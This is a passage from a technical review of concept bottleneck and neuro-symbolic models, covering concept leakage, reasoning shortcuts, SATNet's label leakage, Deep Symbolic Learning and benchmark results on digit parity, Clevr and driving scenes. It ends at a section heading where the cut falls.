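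Espinosa Zarlenga argues from such results that some leakage is benign and that the usual aim of eliminating it is mistaken. An incomplete concept list cannot fully explain an accurate prediction, so a partial explanation with good accuracy is better than one with poor accuracy. He also compared the five largest weights for each species with those of an independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different random seeds.

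This is good evidence that the model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but the unnamed units can still matter. Each may have a small weight, but together they can account for much of the gap between 48% and 73%. A user who reads only the 22 concepts would not know when the unnamed units had decided the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may make corrections unreliable when the data change. He leaves the risk of spurious correlations to other research because it affects all neural networks.

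Havasi and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much a model depends on its side channel. The score is the information that the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the image together carry about it. For the four bird species and the wing concept, it is 1 bit out of 2, or 0.5. Their model can also predict without the side channel when users need a full explanation, but less accurately.

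Without concept labels, a side channel makes joint shortcuts worse. In the four-digit task, the digits can be assigned to the four values in 256 ways, and only 84 allow a table that fits all the labels. If a side channel carries the parity of the sum, the inference layer can ignore the named concepts, so all 256 assignments can fit the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term helps with the rule because it gives the inference layer pairs of true concepts and labels. In a model without a side channel, this term is the same as the method that Bortolotti and colleagues call knowledge distillation. If training covers every pair, it fixes the rule but leaves 48 joint shortcuts in which the extractor merges digits.

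**Disentangled representations** are meant to give each concept its own variable, with no information about the other concepts. Concept whitening, an early attempt, removes correlations between the internal variables. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they could still predict each of three concepts about digits from any of the variables, partly because uncorrelated variables can depend on one another.

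GlanceNets, which Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced in 2022 as "leak-proof" models, combine concept labels with a decoder that reconstructs the input. According to *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* (2025), this work provides a way to detect leakage while the model is in use. The decoder can also help prevent joint shortcuts. If the extractor gives a 3 and a 7 the same value, the decoder cannot determine from that value which digit to draw, so merging them raises the reconstruction loss. A perfect reconstruction penalty would therefore remove every joint shortcut from the four-digit task with full coverage. It would not correct the rule for missing pairs, so 720 shortcuts remain in the last row of the table.

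However, reconstruction can encourage leakage. A decoder draws a more accurate 7 if it also receives the slant and thickness of the strokes, so encoding these details in the concept scores reduces the reconstruction error. Bortolotti and colleagues describe using separate variables for the image's style. The guarantee against merging then depends on the encoder and decoder processing style and concepts independently. Reconstruction also becomes impractical for large inputs.

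## SATNet and Deep Symbolic Learning: learning rules together with perception

SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical constraints from examples. Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *SATNet* as a way to learn rules and perception in a single training run. In one of their experiments, a network learned to solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures without being given the rules. Other researchers later found that the training code had supplied labels for the digits in the pictures, although the network had appeared to learn without them.

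### The satisfiability layer

The layer approximately solves MAXSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many logical clauses as possible hold. In Sudoku, for example, the clause "cell 1 is not a 7, or cell 2 is not a 7" stops two cells in the same row from both holding a 7. A matrix $S$ stores the clauses, with one row per clause and one column per variable. An entry is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the variable's negation, and 0 if neither appears. Normally a person writes these entries, but SATNet learns them, and during training they can take any real value.

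Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between true and false, so SATNet replaces each variable $i$ with a vector $v_i$ of length 1. A further vector, $v_\top$, stands for "true". The angle between the two gives the probability that the variable is true:

$$P(i \text{ is true}) = \frac{\arccos(-v_i^\top v_\top)}{\pi}$$

This is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 1/2 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The layer holds the vectors of the known variables fixed and updates the others in turn until they settle:

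$$v_i = -\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (s_i^\top s_j)\, v_j$$

Here $s_i$ is the column of $S$ for variable $i$. The sum includes $v_\top$, whose own column holds −1 for every clause.

Suppose the clause about the two 7s is the only one. All three columns then contain −1, so every product $s_i^\top s_j$ is 1, apart from a common scale factor. If cell 1 is a 7, its vector is $v_\top$. The sum for "cell 2 is a 7" is then $2v_\top$, and the update gives $-v_\top$, which means false. If cell 1 is not a 7, its vector is $-v_\top$ and cancels the truth vector. The sum is then 0, so the clause correctly does not constrain cell 2.

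Wang, Donti and colleagues also derived the gradients of the settled solution, so training can adjust both the clause matrix and any network that supplies the layer's inputs.

A Sudoku board has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, which makes 729 variables. After training on 9,000 puzzles written as symbols, a SATNet layer with 600 clauses solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles. The better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1%. SATNet did just as well when the researchers shuffled the variables, so it did not rely on the layout of the grid.

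The learned rules are hard to read, however. Writing out the ban on repeated digits pair by pair takes 7,290 clauses, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or block. The layer has only 600 rows, so they cannot match these clauses one to one. The evidence that the layer had learned the rules was its accuracy on new boards.

### Digit labels in the training loss

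In visual Sudoku, each cell is an MNIST image, and a 0 marks an empty cell. A small convolutional network classifies the images and passes its probabilities to the SATNet layer. Wang, Donti and colleagues reported that this model solved 63.2% of new boards. The boards showed 36.2 digits on average, and a classifier with 99.2% accuracy would read all of a board's digits correctly about 75% of the time.

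*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2020) examined SATNet's published code. The training label for each puzzle was its complete solution, including the given digits, and the loss compared this label with the model's output in all 81 cells. This is harmless when the input is symbolic, because the layer copies the given digits to its output and they are always right.

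With images, the layer copies the classifier's predicted probabilities instead. If a cell shows a 7 and the classifier gives 7 a probability of only 0.1, the layer also outputs 0.1 for a 7 in that cell. Since the label is 7, the loss trains the classifier to recognize the image as a 7. Every given digit was therefore a labelled example for the classifier, and the 9,000 training boards, at 36.2 given digits per board, contained about 326,000 of them.

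Chang and colleagues then removed the given cells from the loss and trained the model from ten random starting points. The table shows the average share of test boards solved.

| Input | Loss on all cells | Loss on empty cells only |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Images | 11.9% | 0% |

Without the leaked labels, the classifier never did better than chance. Even with them, eight of the ten image runs failed completely. In the other two, the layer began to solve puzzles only after the classifier had learned the digits. Chang and colleagues argue that if digit labels are available, it is better to train the classifier on them directly.

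Without labels, the model solved no training boards either. Training found no good solution, intended or unintended, so this failure is not a joint reasoning shortcut.

A simpler test by Chang and colleagues separates these two problems. The model receives one digit image, assigns it one of ten symbols, and must learn which output belongs to each symbol. The ten digits have ten different labels, so the optimal solutions differ only in how they name the symbols, and the task has no joint shortcuts. SATNet still failed in many configurations. When the classifier and the SATNet layer both had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs were no better than chance. Lowering the classifier's learning rate a hundredfold raised the average accuracy to 96.3%, and further changes to the optimizer and the classifier's output raised it to 99.1%. None of these models could solve visual Sudoku without the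 leaked labels.

Label leakage in SATNet differs from concept leakage. The correct concept values reached the extractor through the training loss and made the concepts more accurate, whereas in concept leakage the scores carry extra information forward to the inference layer. Rounding the scores can stop a graded code like the one for the four bird species, but it would not remove digit labels from a loss. Masking the given cells removes those labels but not the extra information in the scores. Label leakage is also harder to spot in a finished model, because the model's concepts may be perfectly good. Chang and colleagues found it in SATNet by reading the code.

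### Repairs to SATNet

SATNet can solve visual Sudoku without digit labels if its classifier has a better starting point. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) provided one in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, using data whose labels cover only the empty cells. Their method has three main steps:

1. InfoGAN, a network that learns without labels, sorts the digit images into clusters by appearance. A smaller classifier then learns to reproduce the clusters.
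2. The clusters have arbitrary numbers, so a special loss matches them to the digits in the answers. For each cluster, it compares the cells where the layer predicts that cluster with the cells where each digit belongs, and rewards the best match. The layer begins to learn the rules at the same time.
3. With the matching fixed, the classifier and the layer train together on the answers for the empty cells.

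The resulting model solved 62.8% of the boards, or 64.8% with an extra "proofreading" layer in front of SATNet. The original model solved 66.5% with the leaked labels, after Topan and colleagues corrected the implementation. Its results had been sensitive to random starting points, which they traced to a bug in the gradient code and to the way the code returned predictions for the given cells.

Topan and colleagues also scored the concepts, and their classifier classified 98.9% of the given digits correctly. They did not score the learned rules separately from the solved boards.

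The method uses the images to get the information that digit labels had provided before. It must be given the number of digit classes, and the clusters must be at least about 88% accurate. Four of ten InfoGAN runs fell below this threshold. MNIST digits are unusually easy to cluster, and InfoGAN also picks up features such as stroke slant and thickness, so on harder images the clusters may not match the intended concepts.

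Accurate clusters would also help with the digit parity task. If the classifier kept a separate cluster for each digit, it could not merge 3 and 7, and no joint shortcut would remain if training included every pair. But Topan and colleagues let the classifier change in the last step, when it could merge the clusters again without increasing the loss on the parity labels.

Another system allows a more direct check of the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) describes a method that learned visual Sudoku from data without labels for the given digits. After the researchers removed redundant constraints, the learned ones matched the 324 true constraints one to one. Of these, 81 require a cell to hold one digit, and the other 243 require a digit to appear once in a row, column or block.

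This success depends partly on the form of the constraints. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* that the method learns only constraints on how many of a chosen set of yes-or-no variables are true. The user must also set a maximum number of constraints in advance. Their own system learns constraints between pairs of variables, and they report that it can also solve visual Sudoku without labels for the given digits. Both forms suit Sudoku well. A rule that depends on three cells at once, such as "these three cells must have an odd sum", would not fit directly into constraints on pairs.

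### How Deep Symbolic Learning chooses symbols and rules

Deep Symbolic Learning stores its rule in a table that people can read. Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Deep Symbolic Learning* and tested it first on digit addition, with only the sums as labels. For a pair of images, the system works as follows:

1. **Choose the symbols.** A network gives each of ten anonymous symbols a confidence for each image, and the system picks the symbol with the highest confidence.
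2. **Look up the answer.** The two symbols select one of the 100 cells in a table. Each cell has learned weights for the 19 possible sums. A softmax turns the weights into confidences, and the system again picks the highest.
3. **Score the prediction.** The prediction counts as only as reliable as its weakest part. This follows Gödel fuzzy logic, in which the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values.
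4. **Correct the weakest choice.** Training raises the score if the predicted sum is right and lowers it if the sum is wrong.

If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the confidences of the two symbols and $t_G$ is that of the table entry, the score and the loss for one example are

$$t^* = \min(t_1, t_2, t_G), \qquad \text{loss} = \begin{cases} -\log t^* & \text{if the sum is right} \\ -\log(1 - t^*) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

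Suppose the images show a 7 and a 2. The system picks symbol 4 for the first with confidence 0.8 and symbol 6 for the second with confidence 0.6. The table cell for (4, 6) holds a 9 with confidence 0.3. The sum is right and the lowest of the three confidences is 0.3, so the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. Training on this example raises the confidence of the table entry but doesn't change the digit network, because a small change in 0.8 or 0.6 would not change the minimum.

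If the cell held a 5 instead, training would lower its confidence until another sum replaced it. If that 5 had confidence 0.9, however, the weakest choice would be symbol 6 for the second image, so training would correct the digit network. Each example therefore adjusts either one reading of an image or one table entry.

If the system always picked the symbol with the highest confidence during training, it could get stuck with an early mistake. It therefore picks a random symbol with probability $\varepsilon$, a method from reinforcement learning called epsilon-greedy exploration. At test time it always picks the symbol with the highest confidence.

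After training, Daniele and colleagues match the anonymous symbols to digits and reorder the table accordingly, so they can separately evaluate the digit network, the rule and the sums.

### Results on addition and subtraction

In 2022, the system's accuracy on sums matched or exceeded that of systems that received the addition rule from a person:

| System | Addition rule | Sums correct |
|---|---|---|
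| Deep Symbolic Learning, one shared network and ten symbols | learned | 98.8% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, two networks and 20 symbols each | learned | 97.9% |
| DeepStochLog | given | 97.9% |
| NeurASP | given | 97.3% |
| DeepProbLog | given | 97.2% |

The version with 20 symbols needed only an upper limit on the number of digits. The labels alone would allow it to split a digit between two symbols, but Daniele and colleagues report that the system learned to ignore the surplus symbols.

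Daniele and colleagues also reused the learned digit network for subtraction. They replaced the addition table with an empty one and trained the system with one example for each pair of digits. It reached 98.1% accuracy.

The system also learned to add longer numbers, using one table for the sum digit and another for the carry. Training started with single digits and then moved to two-digit numbers. Daniele and colleagues report that the learned rules were perfect, so all remaining errors came from misread images. The system got 64.1% of answers entirely correct on 15-digit numbers and none on 1,000-digit numbers, although 96.5% of the individual digits in the 1,000-digit answers were right.

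### Labels that do not distinguish the symbols

Addition is a favourable test because its labels distinguish all ten digits, so the loss penalizes a system that merges any of them. In the parity task, a system with the parity extractor can reach zero loss by raising all its confidences to 1, so the loss doesn't reward using more than two symbols.

The system's ability to ignore surplus symbols becomes a weakness on the parity task. On the addition task, ignoring ten of 20 symbols still leaves one for each digit. On parity, the system can ignore eight of ten, which leaves two symbols for all ten digits. When Bortolotti and colleagues later tested it on this task, it did merge most of the digits.

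Such an extractor would also do badly in the subtraction experiment. If it stayed fixed, a new table would have only four usable cells. One cell would have to give the same answer for all 25 pairs with an odd first digit and an even second digit, whose differences range from 1 − 8 = −7 to 9 − 0 = 9. The most common difference is 1, which is right for five of the 25 pairs. The other three groups also allow at most five correct answers each, so no table could get more than 20% of the differences right.

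Daniele and colleagues tested their system on a task they call visual parity, which uses only images of 0 and 1. The label indicates whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single image to the other digit changes the label, so the system cannot merge the two digits. They trained it on sequences of four images, and it reached 98.7% accuracy on sequences of 20.

The labels still leave one ambiguity in this experiment. The intended rule is XOR, which changes the running answer each time a 1 appears. A system that uses XOR but reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every sequence of even length right. For example, it reads 1, 0, 0, 0 as 0, 1, 1, 1, and both contain an odd number of ones. It would get every sequence of odd length wrong, but the sequences here have lengths 4 and 20, so accuracy on them cannot distinguish this system from one that reads the digits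 correctly. Daniele and colleagues report that their system learned XOR perfectly, but this is the intended rule only if the system also read the digits correctly.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems for learning rules from images or video usually receive help with the concepts, the rules or both. Some train the concepts first and then the rules. *Π-NeSy* (2025) trains networks to recognize the concepts and then learns the parameters of hand-written rules, though it calls this joint learning. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses concept labels for as little as 1% of the data to train a network that describes objects by properties such as shape and colour. The program Popper then searches for logical rules using those descriptions. Training the concepts first prevents the labels of the reasoning task from distorting them.

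Other systems take their concepts from large pretrained models. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses vision-language models, which process both images and text, to propose visual concepts and combine them into rules. The concepts have names from the start, but someone still has to check that the model applies those names correctly.

Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) come closer to learning both parts at once in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*. Their system, γILP, learns rules with variables from images that have no concept labels. A pretrained encoder turns the images into vectors, and a clustering step groups similar ones. Some of its tasks also supply the relations between images. For a rule with three variables, γILP looks for a chain, such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y". Where the data contain no named relations,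 its rules use placeholders, which a language model later describes in words. If a cluster mixes two kinds of object, the description will not separate them.

*XLOG* (2026) describes a system that learns event rules from surveillance video while also training a small network to recognize the relation "close". For earlier rule learners, a person defined this relation by choosing a distance threshold. The network's only input is the coordinates of two people, and it is trained only through the rules, so accurate event predictions would not prove that it measures distance.

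The table lists what the main systems received besides their final labels.

| System | Help with the concepts | Help with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet, original code | Correct digits for the given cells | Clauses over one variable per cell and digit |
| SATNet with clustering | Image clusters and the number of digits | The same |
| *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* | None from labels of the given digits | Constraints that count true variables |
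| Defresne and colleagues | None from labels of the given digits | Constraints between pairs of variables |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | A separate image for each digit and a limit on the number of symbols | A table with one cell per pair of symbols |
| *Π-NeSy* | Separate training on the concepts | Rules written in advance |
| *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* | Labels for as little as 1% of the concepts | A separate rule-learning program |
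| Gao and colleagues | A pretrained encoder and clustering | A chain pattern for some rules |
| *XLOG* | Coordinates of the people in the video | Symbolic conditions alongside the learned relation |

### A Sudoku test that scores concepts separately

*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) reports concept accuracy separately from rule satisfaction for a visual Sudoku whose rules are given. Each board is a 4×4 grid of photographs, with aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats as the four "digits". The training set has 250 boards, some of which reveal the correct class of one cell. The image network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

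When every board revealed a cell, all eight training runs learned the right concepts. When only 20% of the boards revealed one, six runs learned wrong concepts, although they satisfied every Sudoku rule on every training board and classified every revealed cell correctly. At 2%, seven runs learned wrong concepts.

The revealed cells included all four classes, so they should have ruled out any consistent exchange of classes, such as calling every bird a cat and every cat a bird. The networks learned an inconsistent exchange instead. They classified the revealed cells correctly but exchanged the classes in at least 99.7% of the cells on boards without a revealed cell.

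Counts of deterministic shortcuts leave out such solutions because they cover only extractors that treat all images of a class alike. With unlimited data, these solutions would fail, since nothing in a photograph indicates whether its class will be revealed. With 250 boards, though, 20% is only 50 revealed cells, few enough for a large network to memorize. A model that also had to learn the Sudoku rules could fit the training boards the same way.

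## Trained models on digits, rendered objects and driving scenes

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models to see which solutions networks actually learn, since counting a task's shortcuts only establishes which wrong solutions fit the labels. They scored each model's labels, concepts and rules separately. On digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts if the model processes each digit on its own, most models came close to the intended solution. On digit parity none of them did, although every model had a label F1 of at least 0.90.

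### Models and tasks

| Model | Rule | How it gets from concepts to a label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | Adds up the probabilities of the digit pairs that yield each label |
| Bottleneck model | learned | Learns a weight for every digit pair and label, then applies a softmax |
| SENN | learned | Weighs the concepts differently for each image |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | Looks up the most probable values in a table |
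| DPL* | learned | Uses a similar table, but averages over the probabilities |
| BEARS variant | learned | Combines one such table with several concept extractors |

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) has one part that predicts the concepts and another that gives each concept a score for the current image. The label depends on the products of the concepts and their scores. SENN also has a decoder that reconstructs the input. Because the scores change from image to image, SENN has no single inference rule, so the theory of joint shortcuts doesn't cover it.

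BEARS is an ensemble method meant to make a model uncertain about concepts that a shortcut may have affected. The variant in this comparison first learns a table together with one extractor, then freezes the table and trains more extractors to work with it. If the table is wrong, the later extractors can only learn concepts that fit it.

The researchers generated their data with rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti et al. introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Addition and parity each have 42,000 training and 6,000 test examples. The other two tasks use rendered scenes from Clevr and street scenes from BDD-OIA. In the main comparison, the models trained only on task labels, and each score is an average over five random seeds.

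### What the scores measure

The concept and rule scores both depend on the Hungarian matching of learned values to true digits, which the researchers compute on the test images.

A third measure, concept collapse, gives the share of concept values that the extractor never uses. For ten digits it is

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of values used}}{10}$$

A value counts as used if the extractor outputs it for even one test image.

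A pure parity extractor would have an average F1 of 0.07 across the ten digits. Suppose it uses one value for all odd digits and the matching step pairs that value with 7. The model then finds every 7, but only a fifth of the images it labels as 7 are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, 1 and 0.2, so it is 1/3 for the digit 7. One even digit also scores 1/3, and the other eight digits score 0. The extractor uses two of the ten values, so its collapse is 0.80.

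Its rule score is close to chance even if the model labels every image correctly, because the extractor reaches only four of the 100 cells in the table. If those four are right and the other 96 hold random labels, the expected accuracy is (4 + 48)/100 = 0.52.

| Score on parity | Pure parity extractor, calculated | Deep Symbolic Learning, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
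| Concept F1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Collapse | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rule accuracy | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The close match suggests that Deep Symbolic Learning did learn the parity extractor, and that most of its low rule score comes from cells that no image reaches.

### Addition and parity

The table below gives the F1 scores for both tasks. Collapse on addition was 0.01 for every model, so only the parity figures appear.

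| Model | Addition: labels | Concepts | Rule | Parity: labels | Concepts | Rule | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | given | 0.36 |
| Bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| DPL* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
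| BEARS variant | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The addition results mostly agree with the identifiability theorem. The bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered the digits and the whole addition table without digit labels. Bortolotti and colleagues call the BEARS variant the only exception, and explain that it trades some accuracy for better-calibrated uncertainty. But SENN's concept score of 0.80 is also below the 0.90 they report for the other models.

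Both tasks use the same kind of images and mostly the same kinds of architecture, so difficulty in recognizing handwriting cannot explain the drop on parity. The tasks differ mainly in their labels, and only the sums distinguish all ten digits.

A joint shortcut must, by definition, reach the maximum likelihood, so not every failed run on parity was one. The bottleneck model's label score varied by 0.18 between seeds, which suggests that at least one run did not learn the labels properly. Deep Symbolic Learning's label score of 0.94 is also below the optimum, although its concepts match a known shortcut. DPL* comes closer to meeting the definition, with a label score of 0.99 and the same collapsed concepts.

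### Simplicity bias

Bortolotti and colleagues take the collapse on parity as a strong hint of simplicity bias, since the models used fewer concept values than the true rule needs. The counts of possible solutions support this. A two-valued extractor can give the even digits any of ten values and the odd digits any of the remaining nine. With two possible orders for the results, there are 180 such solutions among about 1.66 billion distinct joint shortcuts, or about one in nine million. Counting the different ways to fill the unused cells as well raises their share to about 8%.

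Deep Symbolic Learning and DPL* nevertheless had a collapse of 0.80 with a spread of only 0.01 over five seeds, so they ended up with two values in nearly every run. Training evidently leads to some solutions much more often than others that fit the labels equally well. The experiments don't establish why, but the network may separate odd from even digits early on, after which using a third value wouldn't improve its fit to the labels.

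Knowing the rule did not prevent collapse either. DeepProbLog used between six and seven of the ten values on average.

SENN is an exception: it used all ten digit values on parity but scored only 0.49 on concepts. In the main text, the researchers attribute its low collapse to its flexible inference layer rather than its decoder, but in an appendix they suggest that both contributed. The flexible layer would also explain the poor concepts. The part of the network that scores the concepts receives the image, so it can encode the parity itself, and the label loss then has little influence on the concept values.

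SENN's result also shows a weakness of the collapse measure. An extractor that assigned every odd digit to 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random, and every even digit to a random even value, would have zero collapse but would distinguish the digits no better than the parity extractor does.

### Accurate sums with an inaccurate rule

Another exception is the bottleneck model trained on addition without its entropy term, the small loss term that encourages it to use all its concept values. An appendix compares it with three other versions:

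| Bottleneck model on addition | Labels | Concepts | Rule | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With entropy term | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Without entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| With entropy term, a fifth of the digit pairs supervised | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Without entropy term, a fifth of the digit pairs supervised | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 1.09 |

The model in the second row predicted 98% of the sums correctly. With such poor concepts, it could not have done this if it had passed only definite values to its inference layer. Merging even one pair of digits would then limit the accuracy on sums to 82%, because the 64% of image pairs that contain neither digit are unaffected, but at most half of the remaining 36% can be right.

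The extractor's graded probabilities must therefore have carried information that its most probable value did not. This concept leakage also explains the low rule score, because the researchers tested the rule on definite values, whereas the layer had learned to work with mixtures of values.

In the last two rows, full supervision for 20 of the 100 digit pairs lowered the rule score in both versions of the model. The higher losses suggest that these models fitted the task less well, so the cause may be how the extra loss terms interacted during training. The extra supervision cannot have made more shortcuts available, because it can only remove optimal solutions.

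### Rendered objects

In the Clevr experiment, each scene contains two to four objects and belongs to one of three classes:

- a large cube and a large cylinder;
- a small metal cube and a small sphere;
- a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.

A model has to predict the class. Its concepts are the shape, colour, material and size of every object.

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rule |
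|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | given |
| Bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| DPL* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The low concept scores are expected given the class definitions. Colour matters only for blue and yellow spheres, so a model can merge grey, red, green, brown, purple and cyan without making a mistake. Likewise, material matters only for small cubes. These values don't meet the requirement that each one affect some label, so even perfect training on every possible scene could not identify them.

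The researchers also helped the models with a learned rule by splitting the inference layer into two steps, because a complete table would need almost 86 million entries. The first step combines the concepts into descriptions such as "large cube" or "small yellow sphere", and the second predicts the class from those descriptions. These models still did not learn the intended solution.

The rule scores of 0.01 are harder to interpret, because random guessing among three classes should do better. Bortolotti and colleagues tested the rule on 100 randomly sampled combinations of concept values and point out that such combinations take the model outside its training distribution. If they sampled uniformly, most of the combinations would not fit any of the three classes. For scenes with two objects, the three class definitions cover only about 8% of the combinations. A low score on such a sample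 would be poor evidence of how well the rule works on actual Clevr scenes.

### Driving scenes

BDD-OIA consists of frames from real driving videos, with 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "red light" and "road clear". The labels are four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. A pretrained detection network first turns each frame into a list of 2,048 features. The researchers could test only two models, because a full table over 21 concepts needed more computing resources than they had.

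| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.88 | given |
| Bottleneck model | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Bortolotti and colleagues say that these results follow the same trend as those on parity and Clevr. The concepts are poor, but label scores of 0.62 and 0.69 are far below the optimum that a joint shortcut requires by definition. Both models may have failed to learn the task. Ambiguous images or noisy labels, which the theory excludes, could also have limited their scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on actions alone gave unreliable concepts, but weak evidence that joint shortcuts were the cause.

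The bottleneck model's low collapse fits this explanation. The researchers suggest that the model may have avoided collapse because it was so far from optimal, and they expect a penalty favouring fewer weights to increase the collapse.

The given traffic rules would allow shortcuts even in a well-trained model. A red light, a stop sign or any obstacle, such as a car, a person or a rider, is enough to require "stop", so a "stop" label could result from any of them.

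### What concept labels and rule supervision constrain

Concept labels and rule supervision act on different parts of the model. For concept vectors that have labels, concept supervision requires

$$\alpha(g) = g$$

Rule supervision gives the inference layer true concept values together with the correct label. For every concept vector it covers, it requires

$$\beta(g) = \beta^*(g)$$

Bortolotti and colleagues call the latter knowledge distillation. Someone who already has concept labels needs no further annotation for it, because each labelled example contains both $g$ and the task label.

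On parity, concept labels are sufficient only if they cover nearly every value. If every digit except 7 has labels, the extractor can still give images of a 7 the value 1, 3, 5 or 9 without changing any parity labels. The researchers labelled two more digits at each step, starting with 3 and 4 and finishing with 6 and 7, and all the scores improved along the way.

Rule supervision helped little on parity, even when it was complete. This agrees with the count of about 39 million digit-merging extractors that remain optimal under the true parity rule, so a model that learns the correct rule can still learn any one of them.

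On Clevr, the researchers could supervise at most 500 sampled combinations, or 0.0006% of the total. The rule did not generalize to the others.

### Supervision when (even, odd) pairs are missing

The clearest test of the two kinds of supervision uses the training set from Example 3.5, which has no pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers trained a bottleneck model on this set and tested it on the missing pairs.

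| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Labels, training kinds of pair | Labels, missing pairs | Rule, training kinds of pair | Rule, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| none | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 100% | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without supervision, the model got almost every missing pair wrong. All of these pairs have an odd sum, so it must have predicted "even" nearly every time. Arbitrary guesses would have been right in some of the runs. The model may have learned a simple rule, such as predicting "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. It may also have defaulted to the more common label, since two of the three kinds of training pair have even sums.

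Concept labels raised the score on missing pairs only to 0.40, because they do not determine the rule for those pairs. Even with perfect concepts, all $2^{25}$ ways to fill the 25 cells for these pairs fit the training data. A random choice among them would get half of the missing pairs right on average.

The model with only rule supervision scored 0.01 on the missing pairs, which is puzzling. If the supervision covered all 100 pairs and the model learned them, the score should have been close to 1, because a shared extractor that fits the training labels under the true parity rule also gets the missing pairs right.

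"100%" could mean only the 75 pairs in the training set. In their formal account of rule supervision, the researchers take the supervised pairs from the training distribution. They say they covered all combinations for addition, but don't specify the pairs for this experiment. If only those 75 pairs were supervised, the cells for the missing pairs would have received no training, so a score of 0.01 would be possible.

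But the result with both kinds of supervision suggests otherwise. A model with full concept labels already learns the correct output for the 75 training pairs from the ordinary task labels, so supervising those pairs again should add little. Yet the added supervision raised the score on the missing pairs from 0.40 to 0.97, which supervision on all 100 pairs would easily explain.

Graded concept scores could reconcile the two results. Bottleneck layers average their weights before the softmax, so a layer can be right on every definite pair and wrong on a mixture. Suppose the model uses only two values, E and O, and a positive logit means that the sum is odd:

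| Definite pair | Logit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (E, E) | −20 | even |
| (E, O) | 10 | odd |
| (O, E) | 60 | odd |
| (O, O) | −100 | even |

This rule is correct and confident everywhere. Suppose the extractor assigns E to even digits with certainty, but splits its probability equally between E and O for odd digits. An odd digit followed by an even one gets the average of 60 and −20, which is 20, so the model correctly predicts "odd". Two odd digits get the average of all four logits, which is −12.5, so the model correctly predicts "even". But an even digit followed by an odd one gets the average of −20 and 10, which is −5, so the model wrongly predicts "even".

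Full concept labels discourage such mixtures, which would explain why the same rule supervision worked once the model had those labels. It is unknown whether the trained model used such mixtures, and the published scores do not show which pairs the supervision covered.

The rule scores cannot resolve the question either. Rule supervision uses the digits' true names, but scoring translates the digits through a pairing with the learned values. If the extractor uses only two values, that pairing is arbitrary for eight of the ten digits. Even the true parity rule would then label only about 57% of the translated pairs correctly on average. The reported 0.56 is therefore consistent with the model having learned the rule perfectly under the true names.

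Even with both kinds of supervision, the rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs, with a spread of 0.27, and Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the model still lacks the intended semantics. This is hard to reconcile with the label score of 0.97 on images of the same pairs. The way they average F1 may explain the discrepancy. All 25 missing pairs have the same label, and an F1 averaged equally over both labels falls from 1 to 0.49 if one cell is wrong. Two perfect runs and three runs with one wrong cell would average 0.69. But they cannot have averaged the label score this way, because it would then be at most 0.5 after any mistake.

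### Penalties that need no labels

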